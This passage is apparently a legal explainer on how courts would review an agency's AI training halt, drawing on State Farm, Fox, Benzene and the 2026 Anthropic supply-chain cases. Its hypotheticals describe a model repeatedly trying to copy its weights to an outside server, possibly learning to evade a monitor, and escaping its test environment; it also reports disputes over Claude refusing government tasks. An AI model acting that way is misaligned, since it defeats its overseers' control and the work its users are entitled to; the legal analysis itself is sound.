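Independent judges can also disagree with one another. Appeals courts have split over whether the government may hold certain immigrants without a bond hearing, according to *Using Loper Bright to Advocate for Your Clients in Immigration Cases*, a guide from the immigration lawyers' association AILA. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits accepted the government's reading of the statute, while the Second Circuit rejected it and relied heavily on *Loper Bright*. If courts split over a halt law in the same way, a developer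 in New York might get its application reconsidered while a competitor in Texas remained bound by the agency's reading, until the Supreme Court took up the question.

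## Whether the agency's reasons are good enough: arbitrary-and-capricious review

An agency that has the power to keep or lift a halt and reads the statute correctly can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. Under the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test, judges ask only whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

Agencies usually pass arbitrary-and-capricious review. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) cites a 2016 survey by law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, which found that the Supreme Court had decided 64 such challenges since 1982 and that the agency lost about 13% of them.

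### The State Farm test

The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a type that people could detach and leave detached. The department's safety agency, now under a new President, concluded that it could no longer predict any real increase in belt use. The rule would cost about $1 billion, so the agency withdrew it, and insurance companies sued.

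Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, listed four ways in which an agency's decision normally fails. Each has an obvious equivalent in a dispute over an AI halt:

- The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. It might keep a halt in force to protect another company's market share.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, such as the cause of the incident that led to the halt.
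- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. It might write that a model passed every test when its own staff recorded two failures.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

The car safety agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, although it still believed that airbags worked. All nine justices found this arbitrary. Five of them also thought that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. They accepted that an agency may repeal a safety rule because its benefits are uncertain, but they said it can't just recite "substantial uncertainty." It has to explain the evidence it has and, usually, why it acted before looking for more.

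The carmakers had argued that judges should examine a repeal less closely than a new rule. White answered that the standard of review is the same for both. The same test therefore applies whether an agency keeps an AI halt or lifts it.

The rule that judges consider only the agency's own reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization, relying on court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court held that the commission had misread those rulings and refused to uphold its order on any other ground. The commission then reached the same result based on its own experience and powers, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

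Judges also normally assume that the stated reasons are the real ones. A developer would need strong evidence of bad faith to show that officials kept a halt in place to punish it. Such challenges occasionally succeed. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation did not match the real motive.

### Changing position and answering objections

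*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's decision to start penalizing broadcasters for a single swear word. The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to prove the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

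In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court applied these rules to an agency's refusal of permission. The FDA must refuse to allow the sale of a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that allowing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." Two companies applied to sell dessert-, candy- and fruit-flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. FDA guidance had suggested that long-term studies might not be necessary, but the agency refused the applications because the companies had no randomized trial, study following users over time, or equally reliable evidence showing that these flavors benefited adult smokers more than tobacco flavor did.

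A federal appeals court thought the FDA had changed its requirements after the companies applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that the guidance had been so noncommittal that the FDA had not gone back on anything. In the textbook update *Federal Administrative Law*, Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025) interpret the decision as turning an old principle into a more formal two-step test. A judge first decides whether the agency changed its position, and then whether it acknowledged and justified the change.

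The FDA made one error that it no longer disputed. It told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from minors were "critical," then did not read the plans "for the sake of efficiency." The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether this error was harmless.

An agency is therefore safer in court if it is vague about what evidence it wants than if it publishes precise criteria and departs from them. This is an unfortunate incentive for an agency overseeing an AI halt, because developers need to know which tests to run.

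Agencies must also answer important objections. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had written a single plan to reduce ozone pollution from more than 20 states. Commenters asked whether its emission limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA replied only that the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states. Courts blocked the plan for about half of the states. The Supreme Court suspended it for the rest by 5 votes to 4, because the EPA had noticed the problem without explaining why it didn't matter. In dissent, Justice Barrett argued that the limits probably did not depend on the number of states, and that the majority had given too much weight to one unanswered comment among thousands.

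That case involved a general rule, for which the EPA had to take public comments. The example statute does not require comments on a developer's application, so the agency would not have to answer every letter. But if a state submitted serious evidence of danger and the agency ignored it, a judge could easily find that it had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

### Predictions at the edge of science

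Courts defer most when an agency has to predict something that science can't yet settle. Judges have no good way to choose between experts on such a question. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, in licensing power plants, that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, even though nobody had ever operated such a burial site. The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* quotes Justice O'Connor's statement that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" toward predictions within an agency's expertise "at the frontiers of science."

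A halt agency would ask for the same deference when it forecast whether a larger AI model would evade its controls. It would still need real expertise and a clear explanation of its reasoning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and used cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. A halt agency could expect similar treatment if it had experienced testers and a written forecast, but probably not if it relied on a two-page letter that a political appointee wrote over a weekend.

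The Supreme Court added to this deference in *Seven County*, the 2025 case about environmental reports. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad in Utah after writing a report more than 3,600 pages long. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the report did not fully analyze the extra oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should not micromanage an agency's choices about how widely and deeply to investigate, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness." A gap in the report doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval, unless there is reason to think filling it might have changed the agency's decision.

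*Seven County* would help an agency that allowed AI training to resume. A safety group might complain that the agency studied the training run but not what criminals could do with the finished model, and the agency could answer that release was a separate, later decision. But the environmental law in *Seven County* requires only a report, while the example statute requires a finding that the risk is acceptably low. If "catastrophic harm" includes harm after release, an agency that left it out would have trouble making that finding.

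The best precedent for a developer is an older case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, but there was little evidence about doses near the old limit. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve.

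The Court struck down the new limit without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free, so OSHA first had to find that the existing level probably posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall, writing for four dissenters, objected that this made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty under a law meant to protect them.

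The Benzene case and *Baltimore Gas* are compatible. In the Benzene case, Stevens interpreted what a particular law required OSHA to find, and OSHA had not found it. In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor described how much a judge should defer to a scientific finding that an agency has made. A halt agency needs to make whatever finding its statute requires, and can then ask for deference on the science.

### Decision A: two ways to refuse

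Suppose the agency's whole refusal is one sentence: because of substantial uncertainty, the developer has not proven that training would be safe. That explanation is probably not enough. It doesn't mention the developer's new tests, so a judge can't tell whether anyone read them. It repeats "substantial uncertainty," the phrase that failed in *State Farm*. It also uses the wrong test, because the statute requires an acceptably low risk, not proof of safety.

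The agency's lawyers would point out that section 555 of the APA requires only a brief statement of the grounds for a refusal. *State Farm* also allows a judge to uphold an unclear decision if the agency's reasoning "may reasonably be discerned." If staff had written a careful analysis before the refusal and the agency had adopted it, the judge could rely on that analysis. The FDA attached a long technical review to each of its e-cigarette denials. Without a similar analysis, the agency would probably have to decide again.

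Now suppose, hypothetically, that the agency explains its refusal in a ten-page letter. The agency cites 200 trials in which the developer's current model tried six times to copy its weights to an outside server. The developer had replied that its new monitoring software caught all six attempts. The agency accepts this but notes that the model had no information about the monitor, and that a larger model might learn to avoid it. It therefore predicts that the proposed training run would still be too risky.

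The developer had also offered to train in stages and stop for testing after each stage. The agency rejects this plan because earlier models had developed the copying behavior suddenly, late in training, and the proposed tests were too far apart to catch it. The agency says it would reconsider if the monitor worked against a model that knew about the monitor.

Even a judge who found the monitor convincing would probably uphold this refusal. The agency has explained how it got from the six attempts to its conclusion, and courts are reluctant to question predictions like its forecast about a larger model. The developer would need to find a serious flaw in that reasoning, for example a test in the record in which a model knew about the monitor and still failed to avoid it.

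The agency did not have to consider every possible form of partial resumption. In *State Farm* the airbag alternative mattered because it was part of the existing rule. Training in stages would matter here because the developer proposed it, and perhaps because the agency had allowed it before. The agency could safely ignore an idea that nobody had raised and that was not obvious.

A court won't necessarily overturn the letter over a small error. If the agency counted six attempts by the model when there were only five, a judge could treat the mistake as harmless. In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court noted that sending a decision back to the agency can be pointless when many findings support it and only one is unsound. The Court did not decide exactly how far that principle extends.

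The developer's strongest argument might come from the agency's earlier statements. If officials had written that catching every copying attempt would be enough, and the developer had spent $40 million on a monitor that did so, the refusal would be a change of position. The agency would have to admit the change, justify it and consider the developer's reliance. The refusal would be much easier to defend if the agency had written only that monitoring "may be relevant."

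Lutnick's unexplained June 2026 order resembled the one-sentence refusal more than the ten-page letter. It would have been hard to defend under *State Farm*, but *State Farm* probably didn't apply because of ECRA's exemption.

### Decision B: explaining why the danger has passed

An agency that halted training last year and allows it this year must explain the difference, but it has not necessarily changed its policy. The example statute provides for a halt to end once the risk is low enough, so an agency that applies the same standard to better evidence is doing what Congress told it to do. The agency changes its position if it relaxes the standard, for example by dropping a test it had called essential.

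Suppose the agency's halt order found that a model had escaped from its test environment, that nobody understood why, and that existing containment methods were unreliable. To let training resume, the agency should explain:

- what caused the escape, or why it can judge the risk without knowing;
- what has improved since the halt, with evidence that the improvement works;
- why it now disagrees with its own finding about containment, if it does;
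- why it rejected the state's evidence of continuing danger;
- why it is acting now, if an important test is due to finish soon.

The finding about containment needs the most care because *Fox* requires a fuller explanation when an agency contradicts its earlier factual findings. The last item comes from *State Farm*. If a three-month study of the escape was nearly complete, a judge would want to know why the agency didn't wait for it. The agency might reasonably answer that the proposed run was small and that it could stop the run if the results were bad.

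The agency could also admit that the evidence has not changed and that it is now willing to accept more risk. Last year it might have thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe too high, and this year it might accept that chance because it gives more weight to the medical benefits of better models. *Fox* allows this kind of change if the agency is open about it. The safety group would then argue that Congress did not intend benefits to count. The word "acceptably" makes that argument difficult, because people usually consider what they get in return when they decide what risk to accept.

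A new President's arrival may explain why an agency reconsidered a halt. In his partial dissent in *State Farm*, Justice Rehnquist called an election a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a policy's costs and benefits. But the agency still has to do the reappraisal. In December 2025 a federal judge set aside a halt that agencies had placed on wind energy projects with no reason besides President Trump's directive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026).

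The EPA has also rescinded its own finding of danger, the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In late February, the American Public Health Association and other groups asked the D.C. Circuit to review the rescission (Hopkins 2026, *The EPA's Unfolding Endangerment Finding Rescission Litigation*). Similar groups would want to challenge decision B, although they might have more trouble showing standing.

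### When nobody can show danger or safety

The hardest case, which may also be the most common, is when the agency cannot tell whether the risk is high or low because tests on current models may reveal little about the next one. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

Congress can decide this in a few words. Under the law on new drugs, the manufacturer must prove that its product is safe, and the FDA must refuse approval if it has "insufficient information." OSHA had the opposite burden in the Benzene case, because the plurality required it to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. A halt law could follow either model:

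| Test for resumption | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| The agency shall allow training when it finds the risk acceptably low (the example) | The halt continues |
| The agency shall allow training when the developer shows that the risk is acceptably low | The halt continues, and the agency need only explain why the developer's evidence falls short |
| The agency shall allow training unless it finds the risk unacceptably high | Training resumes |
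| The halt expires after 180 days unless the agency finds a significant risk | Training resumes after 180 days |

The example statute does not expressly assign the burden, but the words "when it finds" favor keeping the halt, because the condition for resuming is not met if the agency can't make the finding.

The Benzene case helps a developer less than it seems to. A developer would cite it to argue that the agency must prove a significant risk to keep restricting anyone, but the plurality was interpreting a law that required OSHA to provide "safe" workplaces, and OSHA was imposing a new restriction. The example statute has one condition for imposing a halt, the loss-of-control incident, and a separate condition for ending one. A judge who required a fresh finding of danger would be rewriting the second condition.

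The wording also matters for decision B. If the agency lets training resume because it found "no evidence of danger," the safety group can reply that a lack of evidence is not a finding of low risk. The agency would need a positive reason, such as a successful test of the controls. In court, however, the burden is on the challenger. A safety group that could get a hearing would have to show that the agency's reason was irrational, as would a developer challenging a refusal.

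An agency can't keep refusing an application indefinitely by declining to look at the evidence. Under *Fox*, judges don't demand unobtainable data, but an agency can act arbitrarily if it ignores readily available data. If the developer offered the agency access to its model for a two-week test, and the agency declined and then refused the application for lack of evidence, the refusal would be vulnerable in court.

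The outcome is less clear if no possible test could satisfy the agency. The developer would argue that Congress authorized a suspension and the agency has turned it into a permanent ban. The e-cigarette companies had a similar complaint, since the FDA rejected every application for flavored products until well after it had denied theirs. They still lost, because the FDA had formally remained open to other kinds of evidence. A halt agency would be wise to do the same and to describe at least one result that would lead it to lift the halt.

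### Should judges go easier on an agency's reasons?

Bolinder, a law professor who argued for the fishing businesses in *Loper Bright* at the appeals court, wants judges to be stricter about an agency's legal authority and more lenient about its reasoning. A judge would first decide, without deferring to the agency, what the statute means and whether the agency stayed within it. After that, the agency would lose only if it had acted on a whim, given no real explanation or been irrational. Bolinder thinks *State Farm* set out the right test but applied it too harshly to the seatbelts, because the agency had explained its doubts about them just well enough.

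He illustrates the proposal with an invented law on smokestack filters. If the agency ordered five filters costing $50 million each, answered the industry's objections with scientific evidence and considered the cost, a judge should normally accept its choice. If it ordered a million filters under a law allowing a "reasonable" number, a judge should find that it broke the law, without reviewing its reasons. He applies the same method when an agency does too little, because it can also break the law by doing less than Congress required.

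For an AI halt, the proposal would shift much of the argument to the statute's text. A judge could accept a thin explanation for refusing an application, but would decide independently whether "acceptably low" requires proof of zero risk and who has the burden of proof. A developer could win if the agency got either point wrong. If the agency got both right, a court would probably uphold a short refusal that mentioned the developer's tests and gave a plausible reason for doubting them, or an equally short grant over a state's objections.

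One argument for the proposal is that judges' politics influence close review. Bolinder cites a 2007 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, which found that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, while judges appointed by Republicans showed the opposite pattern. If AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, which judge hears the case could matter as much as the safety evidence.

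The skeptical essay in The Regulatory Review goes further and suggests overruling *State Farm*. When Congress passed the APA in 1946, a decision was arbitrary only if no imaginable set of facts could justify it. The essay would return to something like that test so that voters can change policy by electing a new President. It plays down the harm from policy reversals in energy, since the country has many energy sources and companies know the political risks. That argument doesn't carry over well to AI, because a mistaken grant could cause harm that no later election can undo, while a mistaken refusal can cost a developer a lot of money and delay useful products.

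Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, defends close review in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026). He concedes that the APA's text does not clearly support it, but argues that it has a practical benefit. Because Congress now rarely passes major laws with support from both parties, he says, each new administration tries to reverse the last one's policies, and a duty to give reasons and evidence slows these reversals. He would extend that duty to the President, whom the APA does not cover.

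Pierce has the better argument on halts. Developers plan training runs and data centers years ahead, and a halt that came and went with each administration would make that very difficult without necessarily making anyone safer. An explanation is also a modest requirement. A competent staff could write the ten-page letter in the example in a few weeks, and the developer would learn from it what to fix. But Bolinder is right that a judge who keeps sending such letters back for more detail is in effect deciding how much risk to accept.

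## National security claims and constitutional rights

Judges give the government more leeway when it says a restriction protects national security, but they still review the restriction unless Congress has told them not to. That leeway is supposed to cover predictions, such as whether a hostile state could use an AI model to attack power stations, but not the meaning of a statute or the Constitution.

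A court's deference to the government on the facts can decide a constitutional case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), human rights advocates wanted to teach listed terrorist groups to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully, but a federal statute made such training a crime. The Supreme Court wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role," but it accepted the government's view that even peaceful training would help the groups' violent work, and it ruled against the advocates.

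In 2026 two federal courts had to decide how far to trust a security claim about Anthropic, and they reached opposite results.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. This account comes from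 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the San Francisco half of the litigation.

Hegseth then formally excluded Anthropic under two similar statutes, which the company had to challenge in different courts:

| | Section 4713 of Title 41 | Section 3252 of Title 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "any person" | "an adversary" |
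| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it |
| Notice to the supplier | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent | The statute requires none |
| Where the supplier sues | Only the D.C. Circuit | An ordinary district court |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

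### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its finding of risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought this had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

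Anthropic argued that the statute was meant for hostile actors such as foreign spies. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's verbs, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a product is to operate or control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use is to decline to allow it. Neither verb requires a bad motive, so the exclusion depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also said it owed the department "more deference" on national security assessments.

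The constitutional claims also failed. Katsas found that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then letting the company contest them. On free speech, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding from its wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it can enforce a limit on its product that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. Defenders of the majority can answer that Congress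 put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the other statute has "an adversary." Still, Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with precedent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The case is unlikely to reach the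 Supreme Court until the D.C. Circuit rules on the petition.

### The San Francisco ruling against the government

Four weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favor. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

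Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust," which Michael's memo had linked to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

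Lin ruled that a vendor who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" who might commit sabotage. She also ruled that Hegseth had skipped required steps, since he never explained why milder measures would not work. She found the stated reasons implausible and probably a pretext. The day after the department finalized the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

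Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, and it could not. Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on security but refused to accept what she called an "empty invocation of national security."

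Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product. The objection is a good argument for buying from another vendor, which Lin agreed the department could do, but a much weaker one for forbidding every military contractor to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

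### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes partly explains the difference. Lin needed evidence of possible sabotage by an adversary and found none. Katsas read section 4713 to cover restrictions that a company imposes openly, so he did not need such evidence.

The cases also differed in scope. Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government admitted that no statute authorized that order. Katsas reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is easier to defend.

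The judges drew different conclusions from similar facts. Katsas treated Claude's refusals of government requests as a sign of risk, but Lin found that in one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also thought the dispute over the overseas operation had created serious doubt about Claude, while Lin noted that an Anthropic employee had only asked a question about one use of the model.

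The section 4713 exclusion remained in force after Lin's decision. A developer halted under two laws could similarly win its case under one and stay halted under the other.

### How much carries over to a halt

The D.C. Circuit's case was about what the government buys. The exclusion left Anthropic free to train new models and sell them to anyone outside the department's supply chain. Governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, and courts allow them more control over the speech of employees and contractors than over the public's. A halt restricts a developer's own business even if the developer has never dealt with the government. Katsas's answer on free speech was that Anthropic had refused a contract term, so it has no obvious equivalent in decision A, the agency's refusal to let a developer resume training.

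The deference on AI risk carries over more easily to a halt. At the May argument, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability alone were enough, an agency could justify halting any frontier model. But the written opinion also relied on other grounds, including the past refusals and the dispute over the military operation.

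Suppose the agency in decision A adds that the proposed model could help a foreign military break into American networks. If its experts had tested the developer's earlier models and explained why a larger one would be more dangerous, the D.C. Circuit would very likely accept the forecast. The developer would have a better chance of winning if a political appointee had announced the refusal first and staff had written the reasons later.

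Courts can also reject a national security claim when the evidence for it is poor. On August 7, 2026, a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec as a "Chinese military company." According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. Judges have also rejected security grounds for stopping work on offshore wind farms.

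### Does the First Amendment protect training or release?

Constitutional claims are especially useful to a developer facing a halt under export control law, because Congress has barred most ordinary judicial review of export control decisions. The First Amendment claim depends first on whether the government is restricting speech at all, a question no Supreme Court decision settles for AI models.

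A developer would argue that training is a kind of authorship. Its staff choose the texts a model learns from and decide how it should answer, and Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. The government also can't avoid the First Amendment just by regulating equipment. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, and a developer would compare computing power to ink.

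The government would answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that a training run is a computation, and that the halt would apply equally to a model that writes poetry and one that controls robots. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. A chatbot's words also may not count as anyone's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

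The most likely compromise comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but let the government restrict it because of what the program did. A judge could treat a model's release the same way. A halt on training is further from a restriction on speech, because it stops the developer before there is anything to publish.

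### The TikTok precedent

If the First Amendment applies, the result depends largely on whether the government is reacting to the content the model would produce. A rule aimed at content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. A rule with another purpose must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, which had about 170 million users in the United States, or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and unanimously upheld it because of the risk that China would collect users' data through the app. The justices gave substantial respect to the government's predictions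 even though nobody had proved that China had done so.

The government would probably win on decision A under the same test. Preventing a catastrophe is an important interest, and a compute threshold doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. The developer could argue that training in stages would work just as well, but the test doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

The developer can still distinguish *TikTok* in some ways. Congress made that decision after years of investigation, whereas an agency made decision A. *TikTok* also involved a company under a foreign adversary's influence, and this developer is American. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. If the agency had refused because it disliked the model's political answers, it could not rely on *TikTok*, and a court would almost certainly set the refusal aside.

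The developer could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic successfully did in San Francisco. If it had criticized the agency in public and an official had then called it arrogant, a judge would look closely at the timing and the stated reasons. A refusal carefully reasoned on technical grounds would be a good defense, because it would help show that the agency would also have refused a company that hadn't criticized it.

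### Licensing a model before release

Courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a state board had to approve every film before a theater could show it. The Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- A court must rule promptly on any refusal.
- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law does not protect it.

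The example statute has none of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The agency has no deadline, and the developer has to bring the lawsuit, which could take years. If *Freedman* covered a developer's application, the developer could challenge the whole procedure without addressing whether its model is dangerous.

The government's best answer is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Court upheld a permit system for large events in public parks. Officials did not judge what anyone planned to say, so the system did not need the *Freedman* safeguards, only standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions. "Acceptably low" is vague, but it probably meets that test in a system for supervising dangerous computations.

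Decision A concerns training, so *Thomas* is the closer precedent. *Freedman* would fit better if an agency tested a finished model's answers and refused to permit its release because of those answers. The government could still argue that the model was more like a weapon than a film, for example if it gave working instructions for making a pathogen.

Export licenses can raise the same problem. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without a license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the export rules lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. The opinion is therefore not binding, but a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would use its reasoning.

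### Is a halt a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation that goes too far can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property.

The main precedent on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it studied how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because the ban had taken all use of their property for that period. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, reasoning that land recovers its value when a ban ends and that automatic compensation would push planners into hasty decisions. However, the Court added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

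Courts decide most regulatory takings claims by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and owners usually lose under them.

Suppose the developer in decision A has a $3 billion data center and has been unable to train for 18 months. Its best argument is that AI chips, unlike land, may lose much of their value during the halt, and that a half-trained model may be worthless by the time the halt ends. The government would reply that the developer can rent out the chips or use them to run its existing models. It would also say that anyone investing in frontier AI should expect safety regulation, particularly if the halt law existed before the developer bought the chips.

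In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more urgent work, and the order lasted until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. A developer that brought a takings claim over an 18-month halt would probably lose too, though the result could differ if the halt lasted many years with no serious review.

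Even a developer that won its claim would normally receive only money and still could not train. Officials might be more willing to lift a halt if they expected to pay billions, but courts rarely give them reason to expect that.

### Notice and a chance to respond

Due process is probably the developer's most useful constitutional claim, because it doesn't require a judge to disagree with the agency about the danger. The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a fair chance to respond before the government deprives someone of liberty or property. How much process is due depends on the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden on the government.

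The D.C. Circuit applied this rule to a security decision in August 2026, a month before it ruled against Anthropic. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, had sued after the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making the listing final. The Pentagon argued that advance warning might help companies hide their ties to China. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had to show a particular need for delay, and that Hesai already knew the Pentagon was watching it. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the outcome.

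Garcia relied partly on a 2010 case that closely resembles decision A. An Iranian opposition group had asked the State Department to remove it from the list of foreign terrorist organizations. The department let the group submit evidence but did not show it the unclassified evidence against it until after denying the request. The D.C. Circuit held that this was unfair. By the same reasoning, the agency in the example could not satisfy due process just by letting the developer submit its safety tests. Before deciding, the agency would also need to show the developer its own unclassified test results and let the developer respond.

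The government might argue that the developer has no right to permission, since the agency must allow training only "when it finds" the risk low enough. The developer would answer that it already had the right to use its own computers before the halt. The developer's argument seems stronger, at least for a company whose equipment is idle.

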